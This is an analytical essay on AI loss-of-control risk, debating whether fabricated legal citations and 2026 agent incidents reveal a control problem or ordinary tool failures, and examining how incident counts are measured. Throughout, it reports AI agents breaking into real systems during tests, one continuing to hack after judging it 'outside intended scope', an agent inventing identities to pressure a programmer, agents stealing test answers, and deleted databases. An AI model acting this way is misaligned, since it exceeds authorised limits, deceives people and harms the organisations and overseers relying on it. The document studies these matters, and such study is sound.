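Christiano is concerned about systems whose work is too hard for any available grader to check. Invented citations are not part of his argument, and they may be among the easier faults to fix, because a grader that looked up every cited case would catch them. Developers could therefore stop models from inventing cases and still face the problem he describes.

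### A scale for loss of control

Anyone who treats small failures as early signs of a control problem needs a way to tell them from ordinary faults. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed one based on a method intelligence agencies use to warn of approaching threats. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) define loss of control as a hypothetical state in which an AI system departs so far from its authorised limits that its operator can no longer prevent, contain or reverse the results. They list seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preserving behaviour, unauthorised acquisition of resources, competent pursuit of the wrong goal in a new situation, and gradual drift from aligned behaviour. They grade the evidence on a scale from 0 to 5.

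| Level | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no indicators observed anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators observed only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use, with a consistent pattern across different deployments |
| 4 | Widespread incidents in real use; three or more indicators in a single case; strategic concealment; measurable harm |
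| 5 | Fundamental failure of the means of control; correction doesn't work; harm at scale |

The institute applied the scale in August 2026, after agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into real organisations' systems during security tests, and an agent in a British government test had invented online identities to pressure a programmer into accepting malicious code. Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, helped investigate the break-in at the AI company Hugging Face. She said the break-in "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get" (Patel, 2026, *Ajeya Cotra*).

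The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed the incidents at Level 2. They had moved from test environments into real systems, and all involved the same indicator, unauthorised acquisition of resources. The institute thought the agents were trying to complete their tasks, or appear to, rather than pursue any broader goal. It also found that in every incident some safety filters were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. People could have changed all three conditions, so the incidents are also evidence of careless testing.

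Level 2 may be too low by the institute's own criteria. The institute found unauthorised acquisition of resources, deception and manipulation in the British case, and finding three indicators in a single case is one criterion for Level 4. The invented identities look like strategic concealment, which is another. But there were only a handful of incidents, and the British testers reported no evidence of resulting harm. The report's summary of the levels doesn't say whether an incident has to meet every criterion or just one.

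Invented citations are even harder to classify. The report defines deception as the "systematic production of false beliefs in humans" through misrepresentation or omission. Read literally, that covers *Varghese*, and the court cases would rate Level 4 because they are widespread and have done measurable harm. A Level 2 rating in August makes sense only if the institute doesn't count them. Yet Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do count another everyday fault, models that complete code while systematically failing to make it secure. A programmer who wants safe code and gets code that merely runs is in much the same position as a lawyer with a convincing but useless brief. The institute would need a rule that explains why it counts insecure code but not invented citations.

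Small signs are also useful only if they come early enough. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues expect control to slip away gradually. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) borrows Hemingway's line about going bankrupt, "Gradually, and then suddenly." People disagree about how long the gradual part would last. Gibbs reports that Christiano described AI going from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months. Regulating a new technology usually takes longer than that, so on Christiano's timetable a correct warning might still come too late.

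### Too unreliable to be dangerous

A common objection is that a model that can't reliably get footnotes right is unlikely to overthrow a government. Taking over would require long plans, and errors accumulate. Suppose a plan has a thousand steps and a system gets each one right 99% of the time. If any mistake ruins the plan, the system will complete it about once in 23,000 attempts.

The supplement accepts that hallucinations hold models back from work such as building a moon rocket, which takes long chains of thinking with very few errors. But it replies that unreliability limits AI only until somebody fixes it. That might take years, or reliability might be the last missing piece, so that one clever idea takes AI past a critical threshold. The second possibility is easier to believe because a seemingly modest gain in reliability can greatly increase what a system can do. A system that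 gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete the same thousand-step plan more than a third of the time.

Real agents don't need to be that accurate either, because they can notice a failed step and try something else. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the agent that broke into Hugging Face took roughly 17,600 actions over four and a half days. Presumably many of them failed. The objection was more persuasive when chatbots only answered questions.

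However, the reply creates a problem for the supplement's own argument. If fabrication is both a limitation and a misalignment, whether fixing it removes both depends on the fix. A model that stops inventing cases because it can search a legal database has gained ability, but its training may favour plausible text over honest text as strongly as before. A model that stops because it has learned to admit ignorance is closer to what its users wanted. In that case, the best-documented example of misalignment in professional work would have proved correctable. The supplement says that neither outcome matters much to its argument, because somebody will eventually build more reliable AI. But then the fake cases illustrate the argument and do little to support it.

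### The case from capability trends

Many people who fear a catastrophe don't rely on the fake cases at all. Bensinger and colleagues first claim that nothing stops AI at the human level. They point to the board game Go, in which AI took about a year to get from never beating the weakest human professionals to never losing to the strongest. They then argue that systems well beyond human ability would have the wrong goals, and that this would be lethal.

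Christiano also reasons mainly from trends. Constantin reports that Christiano cited hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano's main short-term worry, which is that AI is increasingly automating its own development and that this could lead to rapid further gains. A list of court filings could not confirm or refute this, and blaming every fake citation on a careless lawyer would not answer it.

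Capability trends alone don't establish that a powerful system would turn on people, so the behaviour of current models is also relevant. In a November 2026 debate between AI researchers, Daniel Kokotajlo put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029, one that would produce AI more competent than any human expert, at over 50%, and Ege Erdil put it at around 20% (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). They also disagreed about how much to infer from the mostly good behaviour of today's models.

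Some people discount this good behaviour because a much more capable system might act quite differently. For the same reason, they should be just as reluctant to treat today's fabrications as a forecast. They can fairly reply that one fabrication is enough to prove that developers didn't get the behaviour they wanted, whereas no amount of good behaviour in routine use can settle what a system would do with real power. But that reply shows only that control is imperfect today, which hardly anyone disputes.

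## The view that these are ordinary failures of tools and their users

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. People didn't have perfect control over early steamboats or cars either, but they made them safer with inspections, licences and lawsuits. Narayanan and Kapoor think the same approach can work for AI. On this view, a fake citation in a brief is a product defect that a user failed to catch.

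Narayanan and Kapoor think a normal technology can have large effects, and they compare AI to electricity and the internet. In a later guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they reject the label of AI sceptics. They expect slow effects even if AI's abilities advance fast, so they think neither a disappointing new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their view. They also wrote there that AI researchers were nowhere near automating their own field. By November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) were calling AI transformative and taking automated AI research seriously enough to make measuring it their first research direction. When they first tested whether agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. The view does not depend on that result, because even an AI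 that rapidly improved its own design would face limits outside itself, such as the years that clinical trials take.

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path to disaster into two steps. First, more capable systems gain more power, and then powerful systems escape control. Yudkowsky and Soares expect that nobody could keep power from a sufficiently capable system, so the outcome depends on its goals. Narayanan and Kapoor think people can prevent the first step, because organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work. They give the example of a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it breaks traffic laws or steals the paperclips, its owners will shut it down and redesign it long before anyone trusts it with a factory.

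They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and that research could settle the question. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements resolved the uncertainty. A speculative risk can therefore still be worth investigating.

### Two failures in every filing

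A fabricated case reaches a judge only if a model invents it and the person filing it doesn't look it up. In *Mata*, Castel wrote that existing rules require lawyers to ensure that their filings are accurate. A firm whose lawyers looked up every citation would add no invented cases to Charlotin's database, however often its chatbot invented them. The lawyers' entries are therefore at least as informative about how well lawyers check citations as about the models they use.

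Some lawyers fail to check even after a warning. In April 2026, the Alabama Supreme Court sanctioned a lawyer who had learned that a precedent he cited was made up and had promised not to repeat the mistake. His next sentence ended with more invented cases, according to a concurring opinion quoted in Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* (2026). The tool may have been equally at fault both times, but the second time he already knew it could invent cases.

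Pfefferkorn's data on small firms fit this account. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible for 64 of her 114 cases and defendants' lawyers for 35. The other 15 were in areas such as bankruptcy and family law. Five lawyers appeared more than once, including one family-court lawyer with four cases in 30 days. As with firm size, she did not compare these shares with all court filings. She points out that heavy caseloads, unreliable colleagues, illness and caring for relatives led lawyers to make mistakes long before AI. In her view, lawyers can now make the same mistakes in a new way, by using a tool that seems to offer relief from the pressure that causes them.

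The duty to check explains much less about people who represent themselves, who account for most of the American cases. Their mistakes are hard to call user failures when they have no legal database and don't know that a chatbot can invent a case. The fault lies more with companies that offer these people a tool without making its limits clear. That is still an ordinary failure, but judges can't fix it by fining lawyers.

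### Why people stop checking

Knowing that AI makes mistakes does not always lead people to check its work. In an experiment described by Scientific American, researchers at Boston University warned students that ChatGPT often summarises academic sources inaccurately and performs poorly on complex maths. The students then used it for both kinds of task. The warning about summaries made them significantly more likely to check the summaries, but the warning about maths had no significant effect. Some students said they trusted AI at maths. Others blamed the time limit, which the researchers had included to imitate real deadlines.

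Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School use the term "cognitive surrender" for leaving the thinking entirely to AI. They found that people deferred to faulty AI less when they were paid for correct answers and got feedback on each answer, but still sometimes deferred.

People may defer to a machine even when the stakes seem high. In a simulation of drone warfare, participants judged whether images showed civilians or enemy fighters, and a robot then agreed or disagreed at random. The participants' first judgements were mostly right, but they changed their answers most of the time when the robot disagreed. Colin Holbrook, who worked on the study, believes the participants were really trying.

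None of these experiments tested lawyers whose licences were at risk, so they don't show how often lawyers check AI answers. They do support the idea that people commonly trust confident-sounding answers without checking, and that a lawyer who files a fake citation need not be unusually lazy or dishonest. They also suggest that telling people to check will not work very well. Sophie Nightingale, a psychologist at Lancaster University, points out that people who never check don't discover their mistakes, so they have no reason to start. Better models could make this worse, because people who do check will find fewer errors and may stop.

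### The dispute over the word "rogue"

In the summer of 2026, after agents from several developers broke into outside organisations' systems during security tests, many headlines said that AI had "gone rogue". In *‘Going rogue’*, a commentary in *Fortune*, Ahmed (2026) objects to this phrase, and to "escape" and "hallucinate", because they make a faulty product sound like a person. He thinks such language is convenient for AI companies, because the public holds people less responsible if it believes that agents act on their own. He quotes the AI researcher Kate Crawford, who calls the result "accountability laundering", in which the designer, the deployer, the business customer and the user can each suggest that someone else is to blame.

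Eryk Salvaggio writes in Cybernetic Forests' *Models Don't Go Rogue* that OpenAI's staff turned off the models' safety mechanisms, gave them a test that included 198 tasks no model had ever solved, and left them an indirect route to the internet. People made these decisions before any agent attacked Hugging Face. Cal Newport, in *Has AI Gone Rogue?*, compares running such agents unsupervised to strapping a weedwhacker to a dog. If the dog jumped the fence and damaged the neighbours' cars, people would blame the owner rather than say the dog had gone rogue.

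Newport's technical explanation is closer to the pessimists' than his tone suggests. In the systems he describes, a program asks a language model for the next step, carries it out, reports what happened and asks again. The model produces plausible steps, and stealing a test's answers is a plausible way to pass, though a junior engineer would know that it defeats the purpose. Newport says that developers' later training is too crude to instil such human norms. This is a form of misalignment, and he disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares mainly about the remedy, since he thinks companies could avoid the problem by building other kinds of AI.

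Some critics of the word "rogue" overstate how closely the agents followed instructions. Anil Seth, a neuroscientist whom Ahmed quotes, said of Anthropic's agents that "they were just doing exactly what human beings told them to do". That does not describe OpenAI's agents. Salvaggio reproduces text in which one of them described hacking external infrastructure as "outside intended scope" and then concluded that it should continue. Seth was more careful in a post later in August, which Marcus (2026) quotes in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. He again objected to humanlike language but granted that the agents "did unexpectedly bad things".

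The choice of words could affect official inquiries. In *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*, Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026) warn that investigators who start with the model's behaviour will help OpenAI present the break-in as new and unforeseeable. They want investigators to start with managers' decisions, and they see no evidence that OpenAI was unable to control its agents.

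This is a good argument about who is to blame, but a weaker one about whether the agents could be controlled. The common law has long held a tiger's keeper liable for the harm the tiger does because tigers are dangerous even when kept carefully. OpenAI could likewise be fully responsible for agents it did not know how to control, or for agents it had the means to control but didn't. A court might order the same compensation in both cases, but ordinary care would have prevented the harm only in the second.

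*From Incidents to Insights* (2025), an analysis of 962 entries in the AI Incident Database, found that having an identifiable responsible party did not necessarily lead to more accountability. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, warned AI companies that human operators will answer for "rogue" AI, according to Bolt (2026) in *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About ‘Rogue’ AI*. But Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, cautions that criminal hacking law may not apply as broadly as consumer protection law. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, calls for three legal changes to make companies answer for their systems.

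### When nobody reads the output

Legal briefs are unusually well suited to human checking because they are short and an opponent is looking for errors. An agent that works for days may take thousands of actions, some with immediate effects. If nobody reviews them in time, the lack of a human check is part of how the agent is used, and one fault in the model is enough to cause harm.

McKee (2026) argues in *Who Can Say No?* that organisations lose control because they have "given away, one delegation at a time" the power to refuse. He defines control as requiring someone who can notice when things go badly wrong, object, shut the system down and undo what it did, and who will face consequences for failing to act. A lawyer who reads a draft before signing it comes close to meeting that definition, but a company that leaves agents running for days without checking them does not. Detection may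 be the hardest part. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that people's ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit what a system can do than have people watch every step. They predict in the 2025 essay that a person who must approve everything will usually become a "rubber stamp", or that a less safe competitor will win by skipping the approvals. Under the principle of least privilege, which they borrow from computer security, an agent gets only the access its task requires. Circuit breakers stop it automatically when it crosses a preset limit, and designers can make its actions reversible. They would also add audits before and during use.

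Courts could do something similar with software that rejects any filing whose citations don't match real cases. A tired lawyer could then forget to check without sending a fake case to the judge. The software would not catch briefs that misrepresent real cases. It would also need a database free of fake cases, and Westlaw and Lexis both once loaded the text of one, *Varghese*. Limits on agents will have gaps too. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" has a similar name to this view but is much more pessimistic about whether safeguards can prevent disasters in complex systems.

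A larger doubt is whether companies will use the safeguards they already have. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the market to provide much of the pressure to do so, with regulation filling the gaps. They pointed to self-driving cars, where Waymo was cautious and pulled ahead, while Cruise lost its licence and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit. They admitted that social media had gone differently, partly because it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product. Fake citations resemble both cases, because courts can easily identify who signed a brief but usually not which tool wrote it. Most of the pressure therefore falls on lawyers, and little falls on the companies that make the tools.

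The 2026 incidents made Kapoor and Narayanan less confident. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they still argue that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But they no longer treat control as nearly solved, and they say it will keep pace with more capable agents only if developers and governments invest enough in it. They admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, underestimated how quickly AI could improve in areas such as cybersecurity, and paid too little attention to the dangers of developing and testing AI. The last admission is the most damaging, because their 2025 guide had placed AI's risks in its deployment, not its development, and OpenAI's agents did their damage during a test.

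### What would count against this view

Any AI accident can be traced to a human decision, because people built the system and switched it on. If that is enough to make a failure ordinary, no observation could count against this view. People who hold it therefore need to say in advance what would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor have begun to do this by joining efforts to agree on indicators that could distinguish between their view and its rivals. They also accept that if they are wrong, they are probably "wrong wholesale".

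Kapoor and Narayanan's paperclip example contains one testable prediction, that misbehaviour "would lead to immediate shutdown and redesign". Events at OpenAI count against it. By Nguyen and colleagues' account, staff saw the first warning signs on 26 May 2026 but did not shut down the research models until 23 July. They resumed the tests on 7 July, two days after an alert revealed that agents had gained administrator-level access to an internal tool. Kapoor and Narayanan emphasise that the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their tracks. This supports the view, but less strongly than it seems to, because any agents that hid their tracks well would be missing from the evidence.

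If fake cases appear in court filings mainly because lawyers check their citations poorly, they should become much rarer in courts that adopt an automatic citation check, even if lawyers go on using the same models. If fake cases kept getting through at the same rate, that would be strong evidence against this explanation.

For agents, the strongest evidence against this view would be a break-in at a company that had taken the known precautions: safety filters on, access limited to the task, and someone watching with the authority to stop the work. None of the 2026 incidents that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed met those conditions. One such failure might be due to bad luck or a badly designed limit, but repeated failures at careful companies would be very hard to blame on negligence.

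## What rising incident counts can show

Both of the general databases are growing quickly. The AI Incident Database lists 233 incidents for 2024 and 362 for 2025, a rise of 55%, according to *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of Stanford HAI's annual AI Index. The yearly figure had stayed under 100 until 2022. The OECD's monitor, which scans far more news, reached a monthly peak of 435 incidents in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. People who fear losing control of AI can take these totals as a warning, while those who think of AI as an ordinary tool can attribute the growth to wider use.

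Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, borrow from epidemiology to separate the two explanations. They point out that a raw count mixes at least three things:

recorded incidents = exposure × harm per exposure × chance that someone records the harm

Exposure is the number of times the harm could have happened. Hypothetical figures for legal briefs show how the three can move in different directions.

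| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Briefs drafted with AI | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Share filed with an invented case | 2% | 1% |
| Briefs filed with an invented case | 200 | 500 |
| Share of those that reach the database | 10% | 12% |
| Entries in the database | 20 | 60 |

The number of entries triples, even though a brief drafted with AI in the second year is only half as likely to contain an invented case. It is just as easy to misread a falling count. If judges grew tired of writing about fake citations and only 2% of the second year's bad briefs reached the database, it would gain ten entries, half as many as in the first year, even though the number of bad briefs had more than doubled.

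Harm per exposure in turn depends on both the chance that a system fails and the chance that the failure gets past whatever checks exist. Srivastava and Sah (2026) separate the two in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*. The 1% in the table could mean that the model invents a case in 5% of drafts and lawyers miss a fifth of those, or that it invents one in 10% of drafts and lawyers miss a tenth. Both would produce the same number of court rulings, even though the second model invents cases in twice as many drafts.

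### How an event gets onto a list

Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an event must pass to appear in a public database. An invented citation passes most of these stages easily. The researchers contrast the events that databases capture well with cases such as a credit-scoring model that gives lower scores to everyone in certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English.

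| Stage | Invented citation | Biased credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: someone can notice the harm | The opposing lawyer looks up the case | Each applicant sees one refusal, not the pattern |
| Attribution: someone recognises it as an AI failure | The judge asks, or infers it from a case that doesn't exist | Applicants may not know that software scored them |
| Recording: someone makes a record that survives | The judge describes the fake in a ruling | Nobody writes down the harm, and the lender eventually replaces the system |
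| Disclosure: the record reaches someone who reports it | The court publishes the ruling | The lender has no reason to publish anything |
| Capture: the database picks up the report | Charlotin searches for such rulings | There is no report to find |
| Scope: the event fits the database's definition | It fits if the court found or implied reliance on AI | It would fit, but nobody submits it |

The chances of passing each stage multiply. If an event has an 80% chance of passing each of the six stages, about a quarter of these events reach the database, but if the chance is 50%, fewer than 2% do. A modest difference in how visible two harms are can therefore make one look many times more common than the other.

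Fraud is one harm that victims often don't report. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for investment scams that used deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio) and found 21 entries for 2025, some of which covered many victims. That year, the FBI received about 4,400 investment fraud complaints that mentioned AI. Those complaints probably cover only a small share of cases, because older survey research suggests that fewer than 5% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau.

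The general databases also miss most invented citations at the capture stage. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026), the AI Incident Database's editor, sorts the 109 entries added between February and April 2026. Ten concern failures in legal, policy, journalistic and other formal documents, and only some of those involve court filings. Charlotin counted 462 court decisions involving invented citations in the first quarter alone. An estimate of how common these citations are based on the general database would be too low by a factor of dozens, even though they are among the best-documented AI failures.

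The AI Incident Database also depends on how much time a few people can give it. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that seven submitters supplied more than 70% of its incidents, and that Atherton alone supplied 149, or 23%. The totals also depend on what these people look for. In early 2026, Atherton searched Balkan news and fact-checking sites for incidents the database had missed. As a result, a manipulated 2023 video of the Croatian footballer Luka Modrić received an incident number in 2026.

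Searches like this improve the record, but they also change the totals for past years. Stanford HAI warns that the database keeps revising these totals. If volunteers find another 50 incidents from 2024 and none from 2025, the 55% rise will shrink to 28%.

Most of the underlying reports come from the press, which is selective about what it covers. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, cautions that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking AI companies. It links more incidents to OpenAI than to any company registered with the American securities regulator except Alphabet, Google's parent. Google and OpenAI also have some of the most widely used products, so their high counts are poor evidence that their systems are less safe than other companies' systems.

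Growing press interest could explain much of the rise. The OECD (2026) reported that the number of incidents in its monitor was increasing, but that their share of all the AI-related events it detected in the news was stable. This could happen if journalists wrote twice as many stories about AI with the same mix of good and bad news, or if use and harm both doubled. The share compares incidents with other AI news, such as product launches, so it cannot show whether incidents are growing faster than use.

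OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts reports into 14 themes and finds that some are receiving a smaller share of coverage over time. A theme's share can fall even as its incidents become more common, if coverage of other themes grows faster.

### What counts as one incident

A more basic problem is that several entries can cover the same event, and some cover no particular event. Mengesha and colleagues looked for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They searched the OECD monitor's American entries on chatbots and generated content that involved death, injury or psychological harm, and found eight matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, which looks like a nearly tenfold rise. After removing repeats and entries about chatbots' behaviour in general, they were left with one individual case for 2024 and three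 for 2025.

The monitor's design produces some of these duplicates. Its software groups articles about the same event within a rolling four-day window. Coverage of a suicide can go on for months, as the family sues, the company responds and a court rules, and the software may count an article that appears more than four days after the others as a new incident.

A single entry can also cover hundreds of cases. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026) is one incident in the monitor, but the event it records is the publication of a research report on nearly 700 cases of AI systems ignoring instructions or deceiving users. That report, *Scheming in the wild* (2026), drew on posts on X and warns that it probably missed many more cases. The monitor's entry lists 15 news articles about the report. The monitor's software classified 14 of them as describing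 an incident and the other as describing only a hazard, because no direct harm had been reported.

The AI Incident Database has human editors and fewer duplicates, but its entries also vary enormously in how many instances of harm they cover. For the same question about self-harm, a language model found two matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. Mengesha and colleagues also had the model estimate the number of instances in each entry. The estimates totaled two for 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. Two entries accounted for almost all of the 2025 total. One was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking, and the other on an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. Only six of the 12 entries for 2025 were about individual people.

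The choice of database can affect an incident count more than any trend does. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,331 incidents involving children, excluding duplicates. The OECD monitor supplied 1,143, a volunteer collection called AIAAIC 141, and the AI Incident Database 47.

### Estimating a rate for chatbots and self-harm

Because so few entries were usable, Mengesha and colleagues estimated the rate from other sources. They asked in how many conversations a chatbot encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when an American user sought support about either.

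They first estimated how many relevant conversations Americans had with chatbots. OpenAI had disclosed in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. They used ChatGPT's user numbers, its share of web traffic to AI services and the share of its users who are American to estimate that weekly American users of all chatbots rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to 243 million in December 2025. Applying the 0.15% rate to all these users gave about 4 million relevant conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

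OpenAI had also published grades for its models' answers in difficult conversations about suicide. Mengesha and colleagues used those grades to assume that 60% of responses were bad until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year. They estimated that there were 2.4 million bad responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The number of bad responses rose by about two-thirds, but their share of these conversations fell from 60% to about 33%.

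They call this pattern "mitigating" because exposure is growing while harm per exposure falls. If both were growing, they would call it "escalating". To allow for error, they ran a simulation in which each harm estimate could be too high or too low by a factor of about two, and each exposure estimate by a factor of about 1.5. These margins were rough judgements. The simulation gave a weight of 58.6% to mitigating, 9.8% to escalating and 31.6% to "unclassifiable", which means that the direction can't be determined from the data.

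These percentages are less informative than they look. Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by an assumed share of bad answers. When they then divided bad responses by conversations to get a rate, the user numbers mostly cancelled out. The fall in the rate therefore depends almost entirely on OpenAI's grades for its own models and on when each model became the default. The simulation, however, draws all four estimates independently, as if someone had measured harm and exposure separately.

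The grades have several weaknesses. OpenAI published some of them only as graphs or relative changes, and none for models before GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. They come from conversations that OpenAI itself called challenging, so 60% is probably too high for ordinary conversations, and so is the estimate of millions of bad responses. Models can also behave worse as a conversation gets longer. Mengesha and colleagues also applied the grades to every other company's chatbots, though ChatGPT's share of use had fallen to around 60% by the end of the period.

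An average can also hide what happens to the people most at risk. Most of the widely reported suicides in which a chatbot allegedly played a part involved teenagers. Many teenagers use companion apps whose characters tend to agree with them, and those apps are a small part of total chatbot use. If the rate rose for teenagers on companion apps but fell for chatbot users as a whole, this method would not detect the rise.

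The estimate has faults, but it is more useful than the 77 entries because it shows which facts would change the answer. It also separates the rate of bad responses from their total number, which people often confuse. The falling rate helps answer whether chatbots are getting worse, but a health service that has to help the people affected should care more about the extra 1.6 million bad responses.

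Better reporting makes this kind of estimate much more reliable. American regulators require companies to report certain crashes of vehicles with automated driving systems, so researchers don't have to rely on news coverage. Mengesha and colleagues counted 537 such crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, most of which caused property damage but no injuries. They estimated that driverless miles grew from 57 million to 187 million over the same period. Crashes almost doubled, but the rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles, and their simulation gave a weight of 91% to mitigating. The main uncertainty is the 2025 mileage, which they extrapolated from milestones that the robotaxi company Waymo had announced.

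Reporters and lawyers have documented only a handful of wrongful arrests like those in Detroit each year, and nobody systematically counts how often state and local police run facial recognition searches. Without that number, a rise in known wrongful arrests could mean that the software had become less accurate, that police were using it more, or that more victims had found a lawyer.

### Incidents relative to usage

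The broadest attempt to compare incidents with use comes from the insurance industry. Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* that insurers could profitably cover AI agents if they worked together to measure and reduce the risks. In an appendix, Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, analyzes whether incidents are growing as fast as usage.

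It builds two indices, each an average of several series measured against their 2023 level where data exist. The incident index combines:

- entries in the AI Incident Database about generative or frontier AI;
- OpenAI's reports of content it moderated, notices it received and material it referred to the American centre for missing and exploited children;
- Anthropic's reports of accounts it banned and material it referred to the same centre;
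- 173 lawsuits about generative AI filed between 2023 and 2025.

The usage index combines monthly users of Google's Gemini, weekly users of ChatGPT, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text models processed, and companies' spending on access to models, which has twice the weight of each other measure. By 2025 the incident index had risen to 3.8 times its 2023 level and the usage index had risen to 19 times its 2023 level, so the ratio of incidents to usage had fallen by about 80%.

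Trout and colleagues tested whether this depended on any one source. They recalculated the ratio 45 times, leaving out a different combination of one or two series each time, and it fell in 44 of the 45. In the exception, they left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, so only the companies' own disclosures remained, many of which have no data for 2023.

This test shows that no single series produced the fall, but it cannot detect a fault that most of the series share. An obvious possibility is that the capacity to record incidents grew more slowly than AI use. Companies' spending on access to models grew 25-fold between 2023 and 2025, while relevant entries in the AI Incident Database roughly doubled. To keep the ratio constant, a small group of volunteers would have had to document about 25 times as many incidents, which they could not have done even if AI had become no safer.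 Lawsuits have a similar limit, because courts and lawyers can't expand as fast as software. Trout and colleagues themselves suspect that growing underreporting heavily outweighs the effect of greater media attention.

Only one of the comparisons takes both numbers from the same company. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold and daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of actions and reports to messages fell by about 12%. That is much smaller than the 80% drop, though it covers one year instead of two. The 12% figure may also understate the improvement, since a company that spends more on detection will find more violations. An account that OpenAI or Anthropic bans before it does damage counts as an incident here, just as actual harm does.

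The usage index has problems too. Newer models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the amount of text they process has grown faster than the number of tasks people give them. Google's figures also include the AI it now builds into every search. Trout and colleagues conclude that usage is growing substantially faster than incidents, but they claim nothing more from three yearly data points.

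The ratio also counts every incident equally. Trout and colleagues think the worst losses are getting worse. Their examples escalate from a refund policy that Air Canada's chatbot invented in 2022, to a Minnesota solar company's claim that false statements by Google's AI search cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, to lawsuits over deaths. Some of this increase would occur even if the typical incident were no more serious than before, because the worst of a thousand accidents is usually worse than the worst of ten. But people are also giving AI more consequential work, and an average rate would not show the effect of this change.

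### What a count does establish

One verified case is enough to prove that a kind of harm can happen. Atherton's roundup includes seven entries about AI agents and similar software that failed while doing delegated work. In one, a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's live database during a task in its test environment. In another, an agent allegedly deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos while tidying a desktop. Such cases can show that an agent with permission to delete files may delete the wrong ones, even if we don't know how many agents are in use. Readers still need to check the reports, because the AI Incident Database accepts alleged harms.

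A list without duplicates or false allegations also gives a minimum number of cases. For invented citations, that minimum is fairly reliable because a judge looked into nearly every case on Charlotin's list. For other harms, it may be too low to be much use. Four people were harmed in the OECD monitor's individual self-harm cases for 2025. The estimate of 4 million bad responses measures something different, and most of those responses presumably led to no injury, but the count of four still doesn't indicate the size of the problem.

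Individual entries are most useful for learning how harm happens. Jiao and colleagues describe a high school near Baltimore where a weapons-detection system mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The software made an ordinary mistake, which led to serious harm because nobody had to confirm the alert before the police responded. A school can fix that without knowing whether such errors are becoming more common. Across the 1,331 incidents that Jiao and colleagues studied, harm appeared more often alongside misuse, poor oversight or an unsuitable setting than alongside a defect in the model. They treat that result as provisional because their coders agreed only moderately about which failure was the main one. The incidents are also ones that reached the news, where misuse is easier to see than a subtle fault in a model.

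Rising incident totals do little to settle the dispute between people who see a control problem and people who see ordinary failures, because both groups expect more incidents when use grows several-fold in a year. People who see ordinary failures would have more trouble explaining a rise in harm per use, and people who expect more capable models to misbehave more often would have trouble explaining a fall. The best available estimates suggest that harm per use is falling, but they depend on companies' grades for their own products and on incident lists that could not have kept up with the growth in use.

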